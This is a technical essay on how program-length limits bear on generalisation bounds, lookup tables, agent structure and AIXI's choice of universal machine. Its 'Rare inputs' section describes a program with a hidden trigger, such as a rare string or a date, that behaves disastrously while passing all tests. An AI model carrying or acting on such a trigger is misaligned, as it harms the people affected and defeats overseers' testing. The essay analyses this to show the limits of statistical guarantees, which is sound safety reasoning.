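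An opponent that already has the agent's program needs much less computing power, since it has only one program to simulate. In repeated matching pennies between finite automata, for example, Ben-Porath's results imply that a machine that has to work out its opponent's strategy during play may need more than 2^n states (over a million for n = 20) to defeat a machine with n states. A machine that has a copy of its opponent needs only n states to track it and win every round.

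An environment that can simulate the agent need not be hostile. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study environments whose outputs depend on what the agent would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent has to reflect on its own behaviour to do well across many of these environments, and propose measuring this ability by its average performance.

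An agent can defend itself with true randomness. Hibbard points out that a player who tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds against any opponent, whereas an opponent with enough computing power can learn to predict pseudorandom choices. Private observations also help, because an opponent then needs more than a copy of the starting program to predict the agent's next action. A tight length limit makes the agent more vulnerable, even if its program is secret. An opponent who knows that the program has at most 20 bits has only about two million candidates to simulate.

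## Short hypotheses and generalisation: minimum description length

Legg's theorem is about predictors that must learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. A designer often wants only a rule that works on most new cases of a familiar kind. Short programs have an advantage here because there are few of them, so it is unlikely that any of them fits many examples by luck.

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, turned the preference for short descriptions into a statistical method, known as *minimum description length* (MDL). The number of digits needed to write down a series of data depends on the model one assumes, so Rissanen chose the model that makes the description shortest. This determines both the model's structure and its parameter values.

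### Two ways to count the bits

In the two-part version, a sender first describes a hypothesis H and then uses it to describe the data D. MDL selects the H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H), where L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H).

Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 flips, with 450 of the heads on odd-numbered flips. Ignoring the few bits needed to say which kind of hypothesis follows, the description lengths are:

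| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One chance of heads, to the nearest 1/32 | 5 | 469 | 474 |
| Separate chances for odd and even flips | 10 | 469 | 479 |
| The complete record | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The second hypothesis gives the shortest total description. Stating the chance of heads more precisely would shorten the description of the flips by less than one bit, and treating odd and even flips separately would not shorten it at all.

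In the sequential version, also called *prequential* coding, the sender and the receiver run the same learning procedure, which assigns probabilities to the next flip based on the flips so far, so the sender never has to state a hypothesis. The sender uses −log₂ p bits for a result that had probability p. Laplace's rule, a simple procedure, estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). For these data it also needs about 474 bits, whatever the order of the flips. The best fixed chance of heads, chosen with hindsight, would need 469. The difference of about five bits is the *regret*, and it plays the same role as the length of the hypothesis in the two-part version.

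Sequential coding is convenient for neural networks because it doesn't require a compact code for the parameters. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the regret of 540 image-classification networks. They trained each network on growing portions of the data and added up its losses on the portion that came next. Across the networks, regret correlated with the gap between training and test loss at 0.92. An earlier measure, which estimates how much information the parameters hold about the data, correlated with that gap at only 0.25.

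Yang, Shi and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the regret, but it is too weak to be useful. The formula includes a term for specifying which examples were in the training set and which were in the test set, and that term alone is so large that the bound allows an error on every test example. The case for regret therefore rests on the correlation.

### The Occam bound

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues linked short hypotheses to learning in *Occam's razor* (1987). They showed that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is also a fast learning algorithm. The bound behind this kind of result takes four steps:

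1. Fix a code for hypotheses in which no codeword is the beginning of another. As in Levin search, the shares 2^(−l) then add up to at most 1.
2. Consider a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all cases. The probability that it gets m independent examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm).
3. Allow each hypothesis of l bits a probability of δ × 2^(−l) of passing by luck. Over all hypotheses, these add up to at most δ.
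4. Set e^(−εm) equal to δ × 2^(−l) and solve for ε.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every l-bit hypothesis that fits all m examples has a true error of at most

(l × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

The statement covers all hypotheses at once, so the learner is free to choose one after seeing the examples.

For a hypothesis of 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is (6,931 + 5)/1,000,000, or about 0.7 percent. For a hypothesis of 200 million bits (25 megabytes), l × ln 2 is more than 138 million. With fewer examples than that, the bound exceeds 100 percent and is uninformative. Lowering it to 1 percent takes almost 14 billion examples.

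If the hypothesis makes some errors on the examples, a weaker bound applies. The true error then exceeds the training error by at most

√((l × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

With 10,000 bits and a million examples, the bound lets true error exceed training error by at most 5.9 percentage points, so a rule that gets 2 percent of its training examples wrong has a true error of at most 7.9 percent. *PAC-Bayes* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bounds generalise this by replacing the code with a prior probability P(h) for each hypothesis h. The term ln(1/P(h)) then replaces l × ln 2, where l is the code length in bits. If the learner produces a distribution over hypotheses instead of a single one, the term becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from the prior.

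A designer who can set examples aside for testing doesn't need a length limit. If the hypothesis is fixed before the test examples arrive, the bound doesn't have to account for a choice among hypotheses, so the term with l disappears. A program of any size that makes no errors in 1,000 fresh tests has a true error below 0.5 percent, with 99 percent confidence. The Occam bound instead gives a guarantee from the same examples that the learner trained on.

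### Bounds for trained language models

A bound is *vacuous* if it guarantees nothing better than guessing. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), for compressed models with up to about 800 million parameters. They treated each document as one independent example. Their follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), reports that those bounds were non-vacuous only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. It counts tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of documents, which provides far more data points, and its bounds reach models with 70 billion parameters.

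Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound and applied it to the Pythia family of open models. They consider models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In their worked example, each parameter takes up three bits, which makes 0.15 bits of model for every training token. Loss is in nats per token, where a nat is about 1.44 bits:

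- The training loss is about 2, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 7 equally likely tokens.
- The bound adds about 1.8. The resulting 3.8 corresponds to a choice among about 45 tokens.
- Guessing among a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 11.

A program of billions of bits can have a meaningful guarantee of generalisation if its training data are large enough. The guarantee applies to a slightly altered copy of the model, with rounded parameters and smoothed predictions, and covers only the next token in contexts taken from the training text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how well the model performs on whole new sequences or how good the text it generates is.

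They also estimate the information in the models by sequential coding. This estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so the larger the model, the more its file size overstates what it has learned. For the Pythia models, counting the stored bits still gives the tighter bound. They project that the sequential estimate would give the tighter bound from around 20 billion parameters.

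Much smaller data sets are enough if only a small part of the model depends on them. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted judges, which are language models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They froze the original judge and trained a small adaptor added to it. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adaptor is 80 bits, of which 64 encode the adjustments and 16 their common scale.

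On BeaverTails, a benchmark with 300,567 examples, the smallest type of adaptor had a certified error of 17 to 23 percent, depending on the judge. At that sample size, 80 bits add only about 0.02 percentage points to the simple Occam bound, so nearly all of the certified error comes from mistakes the judges actually made. Standard adaptors took up 0.8 million to 28 million bits and had vacuous bounds, but they were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points more accurate on the test examples. The compact adaptors still had non-vacuous bounds on the smallest benchmark in the study, which had only 792 examples.

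For agents, Wang and Yang (2026), in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, prove a similar bound on policies that imitate an expert. The designer fixes a list of at most 2^C policies in advance, and every policy on it gives each action a probability of at least ε. After D independent examples of what the expert did, a learner that picks the best-fitting policy has an expected loss that exceeds the best on the list by at most

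2 × ln(1/ε) × √((C + 1) × ln 2/(2D)).

With C = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and a million examples, this is about 0.54 nats per action. The theorem compares the learner only with the other policies on the list, so if none of them imitates the expert well, the learner won't either. Wang and Yang did not train a robot policy to test the theorem.

### Finding the short network

These bounds give stronger guarantees for networks with shorter descriptions, but ordinary training is not designed to find such networks. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) asked whether one could train transformers, the networks behind most language models, to minimise a description length that captures every computable regularity in the data.

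They call a two-part code *universal* if its shortest description of any data set is at most a constant number of bits longer than that of any other two-part code. No finite network can meet this standard exactly, but they prove that a family of transformers can approach it as the networks grow. The construction places a program in front of the input, as extra tokens, and sets the weights so that the network interprets the program. The number of layers limits how long the program can run, and the number of tokens limits its memory. Under this code, the description of each network is as long as the program it runs, plus a constant.

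A second proof covers an objective that standard training methods can use. Groups of weights share a prior with several peaks, so a network whose weights cluster around a few values has a short description. Both results apply to the minimum of the objective and don't show that training will find it. The constant may also be large compared with a real data set.

The experiment used a simple task, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. For comparison, Shaw and colleagues compiled a short program for the task directly into a transformer's weights.

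| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The solution that generalises scores clearly better on the objective, since its description is about 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights never came close to it. In a smaller network that had the same difficulty, the shared prior had collapsed to a single peak, which may be part of the cause. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) still describes more efficient ways to minimise complexity as of great interest. A 1,000-bit length limit would have excluded every network that training found in this experiment, even though a perfect solution fits within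 that limit.

### Fixing the code before seeing the data

The Occam bound assumes that the code for hypotheses does not depend on the examples. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) illustrate why in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, using a function whose inputs and outputs are numbers from 0 to 18. The function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the problem is to predict its output for 0.

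The obvious guess is f₁(x) = x, which gives 0 at x = 0. The function f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19, also fits but gives 9. The function f₁ is one of the 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀, and f₂ is one of the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Specifying either function within its class therefore takes about 8.5 bits.

The second class looks like cheating because Ebtekar and colleagues constructed it from the three observations. If the code must cover all cubic functions, f₂ takes 17 bits. But someone who had chosen the second class before seeing the observations could use the bound as legitimately as someone who had chosen straight lines. The theorem works by counting the candidate hypotheses, and it would hold equally well for a code that gave its shortest codewords to enormous programs. Shalizi likewise rejects the idea that such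 results prove Occam's razor.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that any short hypothesis will fit. About 288 quintillion functions agree with the three observations, and exactly one in 19 of them has any given value at 0. A learner can do better than chance only if its code happens to suit the world. Past experience alone can't justify the choice of code, because generalising from past problems to the next one requires the same kind of assumption.

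Reinforcement learning offers an example of a preference for simplicity that suits its tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), Saanum, Éltető and colleagues gave simulated agents extra reward for action sequences that a standard file compressor could shorten. These agents learned faster than agents trained by existing methods on most of eight control tasks, many of which involved repetitive movements such as walking or running. The reward depended on the compressed length of the behaviour and did not limit the length of the agents' programs.

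In practice, a code can build on whatever the designer already had. An 80-bit adaptor counts as short because the 8-billion-parameter judge was fixed before the labelled examples came in. If that judge had trained on the same examples, the certificate would be invalid. Later choices also add to the description length. Lamb and colleagues add one bit when they pick the better of two levels of rounding, and three bits when they pick from five.

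### Independent examples

The probability (1 − ε)^m in the derivation is correct only if the examples are independent. Tokens in a text are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues first counted whole documents as examples, and the later token-level bounds hold each context fixed.

Recordings of behaviour have the same problem, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Wang and Yang use a public data set of 206 demonstrations of a simulated pushing task, with 25,650 frames recorded ten times a second. If the frames were independent, a 1,000-bit rule that fitted all of them would have a true error of at most 2.7 percent. If only the demonstrations are independent, there are just 206 independent examples and the bound exceeds 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

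The situations an agent meets also depend on its own actions. Once it departs from what the expert would have done, it may reach situations that no demonstration contains. If it keeps learning while it works, it soon becomes a different hypothesis from the one the bound covered.

### Use that resembles training

The bound applies to new cases from the same source as the examples. For cases from a different source, the shortest hypothesis that fits the examples may be wrong. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recognising strings that consist of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. If training covers only strings of up to four symbols, the positive cases are 01 and 0011. A list of these two strings can take fewer bits than a rule that compares the number of zeros with the number of ones, so MDL may select the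 list, which wrongly rejects 000111.

They tested the same effect on small transformers that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and report the last digit. One version reads everything it has written so far. The other solves each subexpression in a fresh context and passes back only the answer. Both were almost perfect on calculations no longer than those in training, but they differed sharply on longer ones:

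| Length relative to the training limit | Separate contexts | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

When the network could read the full context, its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing a digit. This version can represent the correct method with few extra bits, but it can also use shortcuts, such as copying a number that happened to match the answer in training. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that if such a shortcut is shorter than every rule that reads only the relevant subexpression, it must fail on some subexpression from training when the surrounding text changes. A tighter length limit could therefore make generalisation worse, by excluding the correct method while still allowing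 the shortcut. In the experiment, restricting what the network could read helped.

Wang and Yang show that a change of conditions raises a policy's average loss if it makes situations the policy handles unlike the expert more common, and lowers the loss if it makes situations where the policy imitates the expert well more common. This may not show up in the usual measurements. In an example Wang and Yang constructed, a policy's imitation became worse by 0.042 nats while its measured prediction loss improved by 0.065, because the expert's choices were easier to predict under the new conditions.

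### Rare inputs

Even when all three assumptions hold, the bound limits only the average error. For example, we could extend the 10,000-bit hypothesis that fits a million examples with an instruction to do something disastrous on one particular 100-bit input. Writing down the input takes 100 bits and the instruction perhaps 20 more, so the bound rises from 0.694 to 0.702 percent.

If all 100-bit inputs are equally likely, the chance that the string appears among the million examples is less than one in 10^24. Special behaviour on one k-bit input adds about k bits to the program, and the probability that m random examples include that input is at most m × 2^(−k). The altered program therefore almost certainly passes the same tests as the original. Its average error is almost the same, so the bound holds for both. But anyone who knows the string can supply it deliberately, however rare it is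 in the training data. The arithmetic is the same whether a saboteur added the instruction or it serves a hidden goal.

Some triggers have much shorter descriptions, such as a string of 100 zeros or the condition that the year is 2040 or later. A trigger based on the date could affect every input from then on without ever having appeared in training.

Giving disasters more weight does not solve the problem. If a disaster is a million times as bad as an ordinary error, an error bound of 0.7 percent guarantees only that the average harm per case is below that of 7,000 ordinary errors. Even for a program fixed in advance, showing with 99 percent confidence that disasters happen in fewer than one in a billion cases takes about 4.6 billion independent tests without a disaster. If the guarantee has to come from the training examples and the program has 10,000 bits, it takes about seven trillion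 examples.

Minimising the length gives a different result from limiting it. The harmful instruction saves no bits on the training data, so the shortest hypothesis that fits would leave it out. Under a limit of 10,000 bits, a program that needs only 9,000 for its task has room for about eight such instructions. But minimisation also removes useful exceptions for the same reason. If a controller must close a valve in response to a pattern of sensor readings that never occurs in training, the shortest program would omit that instruction, because it also takes about 120 bits and saves none.

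## What small size reveals about inner structure

Generalisation bounds use only the number of programs, but a program's length is also evidence of how it works. If a program correctly answers far more questions than it has room to store answers for, it cannot be looking up the answers one by one.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Before the test, a large team writes down every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next message,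 the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a member of the team thought of every clever reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

One objection is that the recordings would not fit anywhere. Block considers a test of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful ones. That makes 10^1500 conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 particles. The team could save space by recording only one reply to each thing the judge might say. But the judge chooses 50 of the sentences, so the team would still need to record about 10^750 replies.

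Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a machine that memorises its conversations could keep one up. English carries about five bits of information per word, and people speak about 200 words a minute, which gives about 17 bits a second. Each additional second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Ten seconds allow about 10^50 conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth, and a minute allows about 10^300. Shieber put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10^200 bits, which the machine would use up in less than a minute. Even if this estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the machine would run out of storage after about 800 words.

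Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit further, to about 27 seconds, because signals take too long to cross a very large machine. A stricter physical bound on storage lowers it to 18 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds in a Turing test.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes up about 10^12 bits. A table of that size could cover conversations of less than three seconds, or about eight words. A model of this size that can hold an hour-long conversation must be doing something other than looking up replies in a table, although it may also have memorised many passages of text.

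These calculations assume that the designers could not predict the questions. A table can be small if it holds only the questions the judge will ask. Shieber therefore treats a test as a random sample of all possible conversations. If a machine copes with 75 out of 100, the chance that it could cope with fewer than half of all conversations is at most about 1 in 500. With 750 out of 1,000, the chance is less than 1 in 10^27. Even half of all possible conversations would be far too many to store in a table.

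Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, which Shieber accepts. He also replies that anyone who adds a condition about size is no longer judging by behaviour alone, because size is a fact about the machine's interior. The second reply is correct, and it explains why a length limit is useful here. The limit adds a little information about the inside of a program to what an observer can learn from outside.

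None of this shows that a program must be compact to pass the test, and no one has proved that a compact program for the full test exists. A sceptic could still conjecture that the size of any program that passes must grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Mathematicians cannot currently prove this, as they have not even settled whether P equals NP.

### How many tests rule out a table

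A tester who knows the length of a particular program needs far fewer questions. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* considers a black box that takes in strings and outputs strings. The tester knows the length of the program inside but can't read the program.

Suppose that the tester tries N different inputs and gets N different outputs, all of them correct. Harwood defines a lookup table as a program that stores a representation of every input and every output, which makes 2N entries if no output is also one of the inputs. The table may replace each entry with a short codeword, as long as a string of codewords can be read in only one way. As in Levin search, the shares 2^(−length) add up to at most 1. The total length is smallest when all 2N codewords have an equal share of 1/(2N), so that each is log₂(2N) bits long. The table therefore takes up at least

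2N × log₂(2N) bits.

For four inputs and four outputs, this is 8 × 3 = 24 bits. (Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, so the true minimum may be slightly higher.)

Harwood's example is a box that adds a thousand zeros to the end of whatever it receives. Suppose its program is 8,000 bits long. A lookup table for 412 inputs takes at least 7,982 bits and might just fit, but a table for 413 takes at least 8,004 and cannot fit. After 413 correct answers, the tester therefore knows the box does not contain a plain lookup table. The true threshold is lower, because the bound leaves out the code that searches the table and translates the codewords. A program that adds the zeros directly has the same length however many inputs the tester tries.

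The bound is weaker when outputs repeat, because common entries can have shorter codewords. An entry that appears k times needs only log₂(2N/k) bits. Harwood therefore advises testers to choose inputs whose outputs vary. If the box answers yes half the time and no the other half, testers need 649 tests under the formula to rule out a table of 8,000 bits.

That last figure is too optimistic for some tables. If the test inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, an array can keep the nth answer in the nth place without storing the inputs, so almost 8,000 one-bit answers fit within the limit. Most programmers would call this array a lookup table, but it falls outside Harwood's definition. To exclude it as well, a tester has to count only the bits in the answers.

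The bound also doesn't show that the program computes the intended function. It might compute a different one that agrees on all the tested inputs.

### Between storing and computing

In comments on the post, readers questioned whether the line between a table and a computation is sharp. For example, a program might take the last digit of a number and look up that digit's square in a table with ten rows. One reader raised the related case of *hashing*, in which a program scrambles each input into a short number that picks a row. In both cases a small table handles very many inputs.

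Harwood replied that such programs are not plain tables, because no row belongs to a single input. The step that extracts the last digit captures a real regularity in the function, so the program does some computing. But he agreed that the number of different outputs limits how far one can rule out tables anywhere inside a program. The squares of the last digit have only ten possible values, so no number of tests could exclude the ten-row table.

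Another reader described a program that can check answers but has no method for finding one except trying every candidate. Harwood objected that the program must already have computed the answer to check it. This is wrong for many problems, such as factoring. His definition still correctly classifies the program as "not a table", since it stores no input-output pairs. But we learn little from that label, because it covers both exhaustive search and an efficient formula.

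A third criticism was that the distinction between storing a function's table and computing the function hardly matters, since computing it amounts to compressing the table very well. Harwood answered that two programs can agree on every tested input and differ on others. A finite table has no entries for inputs beyond its last row, but a program that computes the function still works on them. Harwood accepted the critic's reply that knowing which algorithm a program uses is usually more important than knowing whether it uses a table, and that nearly all real programs combine tables with computation.

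### The agent structure problem

The *agent structure problem* is Altair's question of whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. His working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts. A world model starts without information about which environment the agent is in and updates as observations arrive. A planning module proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results. A representation of values determines which result the agent prefers.

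His proposal amounts to a filter:

1. Choose a wide class of environments and a measure of performance, such as expected utility.
2. Run every policy for T steps in each environment.
3. Keep the policies that fall short of ideal performance by at most ε and have a description of at most l bits.
4. Measure how closely the remaining policies resemble an agent with the three parts.

The desired theorem would give a minimum degree of agent structure for each combination of T, ε and l. An ideal agent would score 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0. Altair hopes that the minimum approaches 1 as the policies run for longer, the required performance increases and the length limit falls.

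The length limit l can't be lowered indefinitely, because a theorem about the remaining policies is vacuous if none remain. Altair therefore keeps l at or above the length of some policy that is an agent in the full sense. A table for fifty yes-or-no observations needs about 2^50 rows, so a very wide range of limits excludes the table but may admit many other designs.

If running time is unlimited, the shortest good policies may be brute-force planners similar to Hutter's, in which all three parts are easy to identify. A time limit would rule these out and could favour large collections of special-purpose rules with no identifiable planner.

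The research group Dovetail works on this question, and its page *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair, more cautiously, says that there is no conjecture yet, because most of the objects in it, including the degree of agent structure, have not been defined. He considers it possible that some policies reach perfect performance in the limit without any agent structure, and would find a proof of that equally exciting. Part of his motivation is to put informal arguments about inner optimisers on a mathematical footing.

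### Finite automata in growing environments

Altair also suggests another way to exclude tables, which is to enlarge the class of environments until the table has no row for most situations. The post *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* proves a theorem of this kind for finite automata.

The theorem uses a series of finite environments, each containing the one before. An *initial condition* is a starting state together with a goal. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its probabilities of success over all the initial conditions, and its *robustness* is how fast this sum grows along the series. The automaton reads the history and the initial condition as a string of symbols, and the state it ends in determines the action.

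A *lookup table policy* lists an action for finitely many inputs and takes one default action for all others. Its list can mention only a finite number m of initial conditions. In every other case it behaves exactly like a policy that always takes the default action. In environment n, therefore,

performance of the table ≤ m + performance of always taking the default action.

Since m is fixed, the table's performance eventually grows no faster than that of a policy that ignores its input. Suppose that environment n has n² initial conditions, and that the best constant action succeeds in n of them. A table that covers a million initial conditions scores at most 1,000,000 + n. A policy that succeeds in half of all cases overtakes this table at n = 1,416, and overtakes a larger table at a larger n.

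A policy that is more robust than every constant action is therefore not a lookup table policy, and must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a long enough input makes the automaton revisit a state, so some path to each of these actions contains a loop. The post claims that there are at least two distinct loops, but a single loop can lead to both actions. For example, an automaton that switches between two states at every symbol can take one action after an even number of symbols and the other after an odd number.

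This theorem lets us derive a fact about structure from performance, but the structure is very simple. An automaton with two states can take one action if the last symbol was 0 and another if it was 1. It has the required loops, but no world model or planner. The theorem also requires only that the automaton be finite, not that it fit within a limit of l bits.

### World models without a size limit

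In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) derive a more substantial structure from performance alone. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent. An action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals of up to n steps in order, such as reaching one state and then another, and choices between such goals. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

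An observer can then work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, the observer might offer the agent two ways to succeed. Either a particular action must lead to a particular state at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or it must do so more than 30 times. A competent agent tends to choose the likelier option. By varying the number 30 and noting where the agent switches, the observer can estimate the probability. If the true probability is p, the theorem limits the error of the estimate to

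√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and about 0.75 points for goals of 10,001 steps. Even if the agent has a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the estimate is within about 2.2 points at 10,001 steps. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With p = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the possible error is almost five times as large as p, so the agent may contain almost no information about such events.

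The result depends on long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve in the next step, its policy may contain no information about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their procedure still recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents performed well on average.

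The agent contains the model only in the weak sense that an observer can derive the model from the agent's policy. A gigantic lookup table with the same policy would contain the model in the same sense. Richens and colleagues note that they do not show the agent uses the model to plan. Their theorem therefore doesn't solve Altair's problem, which is about how a program is built.

The theorem's procedure for extracting the model is the same for every agent and environment. A program of l bits plus this procedure therefore describes the extracted model, apart from a few bits for details such as the number of states. If the model has no description that short, no program of l bits can meet the performance standard.

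Suppose an environment has 1,000 states and 10 actions, and coin flips decided in advance where each action leads from each state. Listing the 10,000 destinations takes about 100,000 bits. An agent that is competent from its first action must therefore start with a program about that long or longer. This resembles Legg's lower bound for predictors, but it applies to a single environment. If the environment follows simple rules, a much shorter program may be enough, but it has to work out the destinations from the rules because it has no room to list them.

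### Two short programs with the same policy

A program can be compact, behave intelligently and still work in an unexpected way. Block describes a computer that simulates every particle in a person's body and uses the simulation to control a robot. Its program need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a size limit that excludes the table of replies might not exclude the simulation. Block argues that when the robot discusses philosophy, the computer is only calculating the paths of particles. Others may disagree, but the simulation works differently from a program that reasons about philosophy directly.

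The game of Nim is a much smaller example. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of three heaps, each of which starts with up to 1,000, and whoever takes the last counter wins. One program searches every possible continuation until it finds a winning move. It has a model of the rules, a planner and a representation of winning. Another program writes the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and looks for a move that leaves an even number of ones in every column. Charles Bouton proved in 1901 that this rule always finds a winning move if there is one.

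If both programs consider the legal moves in the same order and take the first winning one, or the first legal one if none wins, they have the same policy. Each needs only a few lines of code, while a table would need about a billion rows. A length limit of a few thousand bits would therefore exclude the table but admit both programs. No test of their moves could tell the two programs apart, although the one that looks ahead would take vastly longer to run.

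Altair's requirement of good performance in many environments would count against the binary rule, which is useless outside Nim and related games. But a short program could also combine several such rules, and nobody has proved how many environments it takes before planning becomes the shorter option. If the task changes so that the player who takes the last counter loses, the planning program needs only a new definition of winning, but the program that uses the binary rule makes mistakes near the end of the game.

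## What a limit on the starting program leaves out

A length limit excludes a lookup table for Nim, which takes about a billion rows, only if the programming language has no short name for that table. The limit also applies only before the agent's first observation, and it measures a program's length in bits but not the work needed to find those bits.

### A language with the agent built in

Suppose an agent's program p is a billion bits long on some universal machine U. A designer can build another machine, V, with a copy of p built in. V reads the first bit of any program it is given. If that bit is 1, V runs p, and if it is 0, V runs the rest as a program for U. V is still universal, because it can run any program for U with a 0 added to the front, but the agent's program is only one bit long on V.

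The invariance theorem holds for U and V, but it guarantees only that some constant limits the difference in program length. Translating programs from U to V takes one bit, while translating from V to U takes about a billion bits because the translator has to contain p. The constant here is therefore far larger than any length limit a designer would choose.

A designer can't make every agent short in this way, because at most 2^k agents can have codes of exactly k bits on any given machine. Arguments that only count programs still work. On every machine, some program is the best of those with at most l bits, and the Occam bound holds for any code that the designer fixes in advance. But the choice of machine determines which agents these results apply to.

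Ordinary programming languages have the same effect on a smaller scale. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) mentions NumPy, a Python library that can solve a system of linear equations with one line of code. The line is short because the numerical routines are in another library, LAPACK. Karpathy's 200-line program for training a GPT likewise needs a Python interpreter, which is far longer.

### Universal machines that ruin AIXI

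Changing the universal Turing machine changes the bound on a Solomonoff predictor's errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the correct bit whatever it guessed, so evidence eventually outweighs a bad prior. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can keep it from ever taking the actions that would provide that evidence.

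The main construction starts from any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing. It uses an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. A *dogmatic* prior gives this environment 1/ε times the weight of the usual mixture, where ε can be as small as the designer likes.

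Suppose total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.01. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of the punishing environment. They don't change while AIXI follows π, because both environments produce the same observations with the same probabilities until it departs from π. The expected reward from departing is at most 1/101, slightly less than 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than one percent of the maximum.

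Under such a prior, AIXI can do worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI then settles for a third of the reward, while an agent that tosses a coin gets half. (AIXI does succeed at this task if it cares only about its next reward, because no threat about the future can then deter it.)

A different machine makes AIXI indifferent to what it does. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, every program on this machine begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. All the scramblings have equal weight, so every policy has the same expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes another prior, the "Gödel prior", under which AIXItl never acts.

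Requiring short translators to and from some standard machine would exclude some bad machines, but not every dogmatic one. It would exclude the indifferent machine if the agent's lifetime is long, since that machine's translator takes m bits. On a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01, however, programs for the standard machine need at most seven extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to specify the standard machine, π and ε, and π has a very short specification if it is the policy of doing nothing.

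The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find a natural one by considering how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Since any program that approximates AIXI includes a description of the machine, a short addition to the starting program could turn a capable agent into one that does nothing, and a length limit would hardly distinguish between the two.

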